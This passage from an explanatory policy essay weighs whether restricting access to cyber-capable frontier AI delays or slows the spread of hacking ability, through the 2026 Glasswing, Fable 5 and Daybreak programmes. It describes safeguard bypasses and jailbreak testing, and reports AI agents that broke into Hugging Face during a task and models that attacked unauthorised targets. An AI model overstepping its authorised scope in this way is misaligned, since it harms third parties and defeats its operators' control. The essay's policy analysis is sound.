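# Does restricting access to frontier AI slow the spread of dangerous cyber capabilities, or only delay it?

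## What restricting access means, and how a delay differs from a slowdown

Restricting access to frontier AI means limiting who may use the most capable AI models of the day, or what those models will do for them. Developers or governments can set these limits. In 2026 the restrictions came to centre on hacking. That April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave it to about fifty organisations rather than to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of that arrangement, also said that such abilities would soon spread.

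Restricting access to frontier AI may only delay the spread of dangerous cyber capabilities. Or it may also slow everyone else's progress toward them, which is a larger effect, or keep some people from ever gaining them, which is larger still. Telling these effects apart requires a few terms from AI and computer security, and some notation.

### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model produces a set of weights, the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that nobody outside the company can use to releases that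 include the training data and code with no conditions on use, with several levels in between. Only releases of that fully open kind are open source in the strict sense, and most models called open source are only open-weight.

Every exchange with a closed model passes through its developer, which can watch for attacks, block requests, ban accounts, repair a weak filter for all users at once, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights loses these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers also train many models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can often remove the refusals with further training.

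Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites like Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can run it privately or post it somewhere else. The developer also can't make users install a safer version. Users' control over their own copies also makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient data to a company, and a small research group can adapt a model it could never have afforded to train.

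Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights, though they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a system do what its owner did not allow. Knowing about a flaw is of little use to an attacker until somebody writes an exploit, the working code that uses it. The attacker then has to find targets and reach them without setting off alarms. To fix the flaw, the software's maker has to write, test and ship a patch, which is a correction to the code, and every user then has to install it. A model that is good at finding flaws therefore helps both attackers and defenders, but they have different work to do afterward, and that work takes different amounts of time.

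A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An N-day is a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet patched. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. This gap is dangerous because a fix reveals roughly where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, points out that working back from a fix to an exploit used to be slow, specialist work, and that the delay protected people. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 N-days in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant.

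Xiao and colleagues then gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser. It produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. This somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because they tested against the browser's script engine alone, which is easier to attack than the whole browser. Even so, an hour is much shorter than the 19 days that the median fix in the set had been public before Mozilla shipped it to users. Firefox updates itself and is among the faster products at getting fixes to users.

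Elsewhere, patches have for years waited weeks or months to be installed, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. This is partly due to carelessness and partly due to testing. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that a bad patch can break a working system, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024, so makers and administrators both test patches first.

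According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws. The spread of an ability differs from the spread of its use, and criminals may gain an ability well before they use it, if they use it at all.

### The forms restriction takes

The strictest way to restrict access to a model is not to release it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, places this at the far end of a scale from promoting access to managing it to denying it by default. Only the developer and governments can then use the model's hacking ability, and other defenders benefit only from any fixes those users produce.

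Limiting a preview to vetted users is a less severe restriction. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way, to companies and open-source groups whose software a great many others depend on. Since October 2026, Anthropic has run three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

A developer can also sell the model to everyone and block dangerous requests. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5, which hands certain cyber requests to a weaker model. Vetted users get the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The restriction is a filter around the model, so it works only as long as the filter does. Anthropic accepted that at launch the filter would also catch some legitimate security work.

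Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order lasted until 30 June, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to restrict access, but they can delay releasing the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 and let selected security partners use the model first. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after publication, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

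All five forms limit the use of a model that already exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier", a phrase that became common in 2026, as moderating when developers build models above a given level of capability. Pacing would change when an ability first exists anywhere, whereas restricted access affects only what happens afterwards.

### Delay, slowdown and containment

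A delay means that others reach each level of capability later but progress at the same pace. A slowdown means that they take longer to get from one level to the next than they would have without the restriction. Containment means that some people never get the capability.

Let c stand for a level of hacking ability, for instance completing a set attack on a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers try out models. Write F(c) for the date on which a restricted model first reaches c. Write U(c) for the date on which the first unrestricted source reaches it, where an unrestricted source is any route by which people whom nobody has vetted get the ability. Published weights are the obvious route. A public service with weak safeguards is another, and so is a leak; one group got into Mythos early on through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Then

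time bought by restriction ≤ U(c) − F(c)

The sign is "at most" because the developer might not have given everyone the full ability on day F(c) even without the restriction. It might have spent six weeks on testing, or sold the model with the worst requests blocked, and any delay that would have happened anyway is not an effect of the restriction. For the same reason, holding back open weights for two weeks delays the spread by at most two weeks, and not at all if an equally able model can already be downloaded.

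U(c) − F(c) can also be shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models, the figure that researchers usually measure. This happens if a leak or a badly guarded service provides access before open weights do.

An invented example shows the difference between delay and slowdown. Suppose a developer's models can first find flaws in ordinary programs (level 1) in January 2030, write exploits for those flaws (level 2) in May, and carry out a whole attack on a company network (level 3) in September. If the developer sold each model immediately with nothing blocked, U(c) would equal F(c) at every level. Instead, it restricts all three, and the first unrestricted source at each level is a rival's open-weight model.

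| Level | Restricted model, F(c) | Unrestricted source, U(c), under pure delay | Unrestricted source, U(c), under slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2030 | July 2030 | July 2030 |
| 2 | May 2030 | November 2030 | January 2031 |
| 3 | September 2030 | March 2031 | July 2031 |

Under pure delay, the restriction doesn't affect the rivals, who would have published in July, November and March whatever the developer did. It only keeps outsiders from using the developer's own model in the meantime. Outsiders get each level six months later than they otherwise would, and the levels still arrive four months apart.

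The slowdown column has the same restriction but different rivals. These rivals had relied on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. Their first model was nearly finished, so it still comes out in July. After that, they have to work out for themselves what they used to copy, and each step takes six months instead of four. By level 3, the gap between F(c) and U(c) is ten months. Six of those months come from outsiders having to wait for a rival's model instead of using the developer's, and the other four come from the rivals' slower progress.

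A widening gap does not by itself show a slowdown. If the developer in the pure-delay case had reached level 3 in July rather than September, the gap at level 3 would have been eight months instead of six, even though the rivals moved exactly as before. Evidence of a slowdown has to come from comparing the spacing of the U(c) dates with what it would have been without the restriction, which nobody can observe. Rivals may take longer over a step because they are short of chips, or because level 3 is harder than level 2. Restriction could even shorten the steps. According to Just Security, being shut out of Mythos will raise the stakes for Chinese companies racing to keep up.

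### Why containment is the hardest to get

In the notation, containment means that for some people U(c) never arrives. The main argument against expecting this is about cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model a developer that spends a sum i on computing power for training and gets a model of performance p:

p = f_t(i), with f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i)

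The function f_t gives the performance that a given amount of money buys at time t. It rises over time because chips provide more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given performance the "access effect", which lets more people reach that performance each year. They call the rising performance available for a given budget the "performance effect", which means the biggest spenders also move ahead and tend to reach each new capability first. In their illustration, a large investor reaches a dangerous capability at time 1, a mid-sized company at time 2 and an individual at time 3.

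That queue assumes that everyone has to train their own model, a simplification that Pilz and colleagues later drop. Once one developer publishes the weights of a model at level c, those behind it in the queue no longer need to train their own, so they all reach that level at the same time. Containment therefore requires every developer capable of reaching c to withhold its weights, including developers in countries unwilling to cooperate.

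In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Limits on the largest computing clusters may work for the frontier. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and in her estimate it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a good gaming chip. A government trying to contain it would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. Toner's argument is against trying to contain a capability indefinitely, and she favours limited efforts to delay its spread.

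### What a delay is worth

Toner calls the period between the frontier reaching a capability and everyone else having it an "adaptation buffer". Its value depends on how long defenders need. In the invented example, the buffer is six months. A browser maker that can find flaws, fix them and ship the fixes in two months will have dealt with those a level-1 model can find well before July 2030, so for its users a pure delay achieves nearly everything a restriction could. A hospital that needs fourteen months to replace its equipment would not be ready by July, or even after the ten months of the slowdown case, so a slowdown is not automatically worth more than a delay. The gap that AISI measured for open-weight models in mid-2026 was four to seven months, which is longer than the browser maker needs but shorter than the hospital needs.

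A constant delay also applies to each new level. In the example, defenders get six months for level 1 and another six for level 2, but the two periods overlap because level 2 arrives in May, two months before the first period ends. Defenders who need all six months for each level will have to work on both during those two months.

Preparation can start before F(c), because people can often see a capability coming. Toner says better forecasting can lengthen the buffer, as can delaying general availability. The buffer can also shrink without warning. Toner mentions that somebody might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case U(c) would arrive without a new release.

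A delay helps only if defenders use the time. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, write that a head start "means nothing if squandered". They also acknowledge that managed access holds back useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer says about its model, and divides organisations into those that have the technology and those that do not. These drawbacks last as long as the delay does, including any months in which defenders have finished their work or lack the means to do it.

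## Restrictions placed on cyber-capable models in 2026

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. In 2026 developers were worried about hacking instead, and they had working exploits as evidence.

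### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven organisations joined its Project Glasswing as launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

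Anthropic justified these measures by pointing to what Mythos Preview had already done, mostly without human guidance. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to have access first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably stop a member of the public from using the model in an attack, and planned to test new ones on a less capable Claude Opus model.

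On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They were in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools available, far more than the roughly 200 organisations Glasswing had reached.

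### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI had already begun vetting security professionals through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it launched in February 2026 alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI product releases. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber and set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It still gave the most permissive access to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

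By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Vetted users got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the fewest requests, and OpenAI offered it as a preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, for jobs such as mock attacks on consenting clients.

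OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because it had trained the model mainly to refuse less. Most of the hacking ability was therefore already in GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, though behind refusals and filters. An outsider could sign up for GPT-5.5 and look for a way past those safeguards, whereas someone outside Glasswing would have needed a leak or a theft to get Mythos Preview.

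### One model under two names

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement on 9 June, when it released one model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards, and Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing's members. The release came nine weeks after Glasswing launched and one week after the June expansion. At the time of the expansion, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. When it launched Fable 5, it wrote that months of work had made its safeguards robust enough.

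The safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including false alarms.

Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation. Anthropic had previously caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models, and it worried that a copy of Fable 5 would be released without safeguards. Blocking distillation could slow down rivals, whereas the cyber filter only limits users' access to capabilities the model already has.

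Anthropic tested the filter before launch. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks when the classifiers were on and testers did not try to evade them. In more than 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such techniques, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch users before they did much damage. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

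Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to add users steadily, in consultation with the US government.

### The June suspension

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

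The department used export controls, which require companies to get permission before transferring sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes an order requiring US approval before foreign nationals could use the models, and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing equipment. This order applied to people who only sent requests to a model on the company's own service and never received its weights.

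Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. LBC, a British broadcaster, reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available.

The government had not published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The public account of the reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the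 flaw.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a bypass that finds minor flaws might be a step toward one that finds serious ones. But for the particular abilities in the report, the comparison is hard to dispute. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so attackers could have those abilities whether or not Fable 5 was online.

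Anthropic complied but objected to the decision. It said that if every frontier developer had to withdraw a product over one narrow bypass, new releases would halt, since no developer could make a model immune to bypasses. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear procedures and a technical basis.

Access came back in steps:

| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
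|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Some US organisations, after government approval |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Some US organisations, with talks continuing over the other members |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

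During the suspension, most users abroad lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, just as Americans did. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the rest of Glasswing, including the foreign members. Several foreign members had joined less than four weeks earlier to protect infrastructure in their own countries. The order also worried people who had lost nothing yet. Dean Ball, a former White House official who had contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, warned that users should expect to have to prove their citizenship.

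There was no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Existing tools include weaker AI models, so the same bypass would become less serious as open-weight models improved.

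### A second model held back

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access.

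OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 organisations. The White House cleared the model in early July, after technical tests and talks with the company, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The public waited about two weeks for OpenAI's model, whereas Anthropic's customers had lost a product they were already using, some of them in defensive work.

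### The release of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released a large new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order against Anthropic. Accounts date the release to either 13 or 16 June because it happened in two stages. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June, and the company published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. NVIDIA also gives 16 June as the date of publication on Hugging Face, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found the same date in the site's own records. 16 June, four days after the order, is the relevant date for the spread of a capability, because until then Z.ai could still cut users off.

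The Chinese company Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in response to Washington's order against an American model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, training a model that size takes far longer than a day, and subscribers were using it the day after the letter arrived. At most, the order could have changed the day Z.ai chose to publish it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the release one day after the order and links the two, arguing that American restrictions make open-weight models more attractive to customers, which may be true.

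The release of GLM-5.2 does not show that the suspension failed, because the suspension could not have stopped a model that another company had already finished. GLM-5.2 would also have to match Fable 5's underlying model at hacking to replace what the government was worried about. The DeepLearning.AI article compares the models on office work. On a test of writing spreadsheets, presentations and memos, GLM-5.2 scored 1,266, behind Opus 4.8 at 1,356 and Fable 5 at 1,587. Even a perfect match in hacking would mean only that the suspension could have delayed the spread of that capability very briefly. It would not show whether losing access had changed how fast Z.ai worked.

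GLM-5.2's lower score isn't evidence that the suspension worked either, because that gap also predates 12 June. An effect on rivals' pace could appear only in models they trained at least partly after that date. Even there, it would probably be small, because the suspension lasted 18 days, Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, and Fable 5 had diverted the distillation attempts it detected since its release.

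### Wider vetting, stronger models

In early August, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after the model reached "critical" hacking ability in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Critical is the top level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, with that rating.

On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access for defenders into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general-purpose models without the outer filters. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work, including a new one called GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5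 percent of these requests with its filters on and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

Applicants to either tier have to prove their identity, sign legal statements about their work and accept monitoring. From September, individuals also had to log in with a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

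GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first for a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier due to get access over the following weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the group small because of what attackers could do with the model. Researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

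Restricting GPT-6 Cyber withholds less capability than these figures suggest. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, but the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI was concerned about accidents as well as misuse. In July, AI agents in its test environments had broken into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task, so the company trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher had authorised. In a test that included easy but forbidden targets and gave no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Vetting users would not prevent such accidents, since the user may have done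 nothing wrong.

Google adopted a similar policy in September, offering Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first and without the cyber safeguards through a programme called Fairwind. On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's partner list with its three-tier Cyber Verification Program and moved existing members into the Specialized Access tier. Security teams in every tier get Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the usual blocks.

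The companies were now trying to reach as many defenders as they could. OpenAI advertised $1 billion in credits for them on its *Daybreak* page. Its paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, called the period a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking ability became widely available. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the version current in November, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price of Mythos Preview. Access to Mythos 5.2 was still limited to vetted organisations, though the public could use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

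### The November pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause has no set end date and is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

The same essay announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that staff could improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of making a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

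The training delay is a form of pacing, while the pause on general release restricts access. The pause withholds not only the new models' hacking abilities but everything else they can do, from ordinary programming to scientific research. Since June, Anthropic had kept most such uses available by selling Fable to everyone and blocking dangerous requests.

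## The case that restriction buys useful time

Most people who defend these restrictions expect hacking ability to spread anyway. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic wrote that it expected wide access within months. Just Security wrote that "restricting release only buys time." In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, Goldstein calls Project Glasswing responsible and necessary but thinks efforts to contain the ability will probably fail. Their case depends on what defenders can do with a few months.

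Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws no other tool can. If it sells the model to everyone on the same day, attackers and defenders start together, but defenders have the slower job of getting a fix onto every machine. If defenders get the model first, they can do some of that work before attackers start. According to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev, Anthropic's researchers said in April that the technology should help defenders more in the long run, but that the transition may favour attackers.

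Restricting a model buys useful time only if the model is better than anything freely available. Defenders who get it early also have to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, and the months gained have to be enough for that work. The fixes have to keep protecting people after the model's cyber capabilities spread.

Supporters of this view differ on what should accompany the restriction. AISI says the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders who have the best closed models "a preparation time". That gap would exist without Glasswing, but it only helps defenders prepare if attackers can't freely use the closed models too. The Just Security article argues that Glasswing leaves too much to one company's judgement. It calls for safeguards on every model with dangerous cyber capabilities, including Chinese ones, which would take regulation and negotiation.

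The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) emphasizes public spending more. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, it estimated that America's adversaries could have Mythos-level models by November 2026. It wanted the US government to pay to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and to enforce chip export controls so that rivals would have less computing power for hacking.

### Adaptation and the buffer

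*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm from an AI capability through five steps. Somebody develops it, it becomes available to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restricting access acts on the second step. Adaptation means acting on the last three, taking the capability and its spread as given. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples of adaptation include better detection of intruders, AI that finds and patches flaws, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting a power grid.

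Pilz and colleagues found that training keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to make limits on development and availability less practical, but they still recommend that developers release frontier models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

The "adaptation buffer" that Toner described in 2025 is useful partly because people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Much of the preparation she suggests, such as teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threat and planning how to recover from a large attack, doesn't require the restricted model. In April, a water company outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to search its control software for vulnerabilities, but it could check its backups and disconnect equipment that didn't need to be online. It had a reason to use the delay this way because Anthropic had announced what the model could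 do rather than keeping it secret.

Toner thinks defenders will be able to use the newest model to stop attacks made with older ones to some extent in some cases, but she treats this as only one part of the preparation.

### Giving defenders the capability first

*Asymmetry by Design* uses the term "differential access" for shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have the advantage. This requires developers to help defenders as well as keep attackers out, because many defenders lack the money or staff to adopt a new tool even when they are allowed to use it.

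The report recommends giving defenders access according to how safely they can handle the model and how many other people their work protects. Makers of operating systems do well on both, because they have skilled security staff and one fix from them can protect millions of users. In the report's sample scheme, organisations like these get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to write demonstration exploits but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model with safeguards. Most of Glasswing's launch partners would belong in the first group, while OpenAI's three levels of access in May more closely resembled the full three-tier scheme.

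Schools, hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to use such a model themselves. The report suggests that a government or developer could run the model for them, attacking their systems with permission and showing them what to repair. It also warns that overly narrow access could create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal a model or build their own while most defenders have nothing comparable.

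### A lead over what is freely available

Mythos Preview had a large lead over earlier models. The research group Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, and found a major advance. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. This concern was one of the main reasons for the limited release. In AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to IAPS. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

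These comparisons may overstate how far open-weight models lag in practice. Attackers can build a model into a larger system that gives it tools and keeps track of the attack, and IAPS notes that weaker models in such systems have outperformed stronger ones working alone. Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5, from 2024, completed simulated attacks this way and beat several larger models without such help. AISI also says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its tests to get the most out of them. A fair test of this premise would give the freely available model the best tools an attacker could plausibly build.

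The time gained by restricting a model also depends on rival closed models. AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it had seen, and OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. If attackers could easily get past those safeguards, keeping Mythos Preview private would gain much less time than the lag in open-weight models suggests.

The case for restriction depends heavily on rivals taking longer than a few weeks to match the restricted model. This premise would be false if an unrestricted source matched the model on the same tests, with comparable tools and budget, within weeks of defenders first using it. In this case it took longer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models "have now arrived".

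### Finding the flaws that attackers would find

Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. How much this helped depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found and used. A defender and an attacker running similar models on the same program will mostly find the same flaws if it has a few dozen that a strong model can find. With tens of thousands, they may find almost entirely different ones, and the attacker will still have many to use after the defender's are fixed.

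IAPS argues that individual zero-days may become less valuable to attackers as automated searching spreads, because more people will discover the same flaws independently. But it expects countries with a lot of computing power to search on demand for flaws in the particular software a target uses. Such a search could find flaws that a general sweep of popular software missed.

Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 600 of the 1,000 flaws that attackers with an equally good model would find in a set of programs. Software makers fix 420 of them before the ability spreads. An attacker facing a fully updated machine still has 580 flaws to choose from, but many modern attacks need several at once. IAPS describes a case in which Mythos Preview combined four to break through a browser's defences. If the 420 fixes fall at random, the chance that all four flaws in such a chain remain is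 0.58⁴, or about 11 percent, so the fixes would break about 89 percent of these chains. Attackers can look for replacements, so the real benefit would be smaller, but fixing fewer than half of the flaws could still make these attacks much harder.

Early access also has to reach the people who can write the fixes. In April, IAPS could not identify any major maker of industrial control equipment among Glasswing's members, and the only open-source participant it knew of was the Linux Foundation. The June expansion added many power and water organisations, but a power company that finds a flaw in equipment it bought usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

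Once a capability has spread, investigators could compare software that defenders had searched early with similar software they had not. If attackers found usable flaws just as easily in both, this premise would be false, no matter how many flaws defenders had reported.

### Fixes that last

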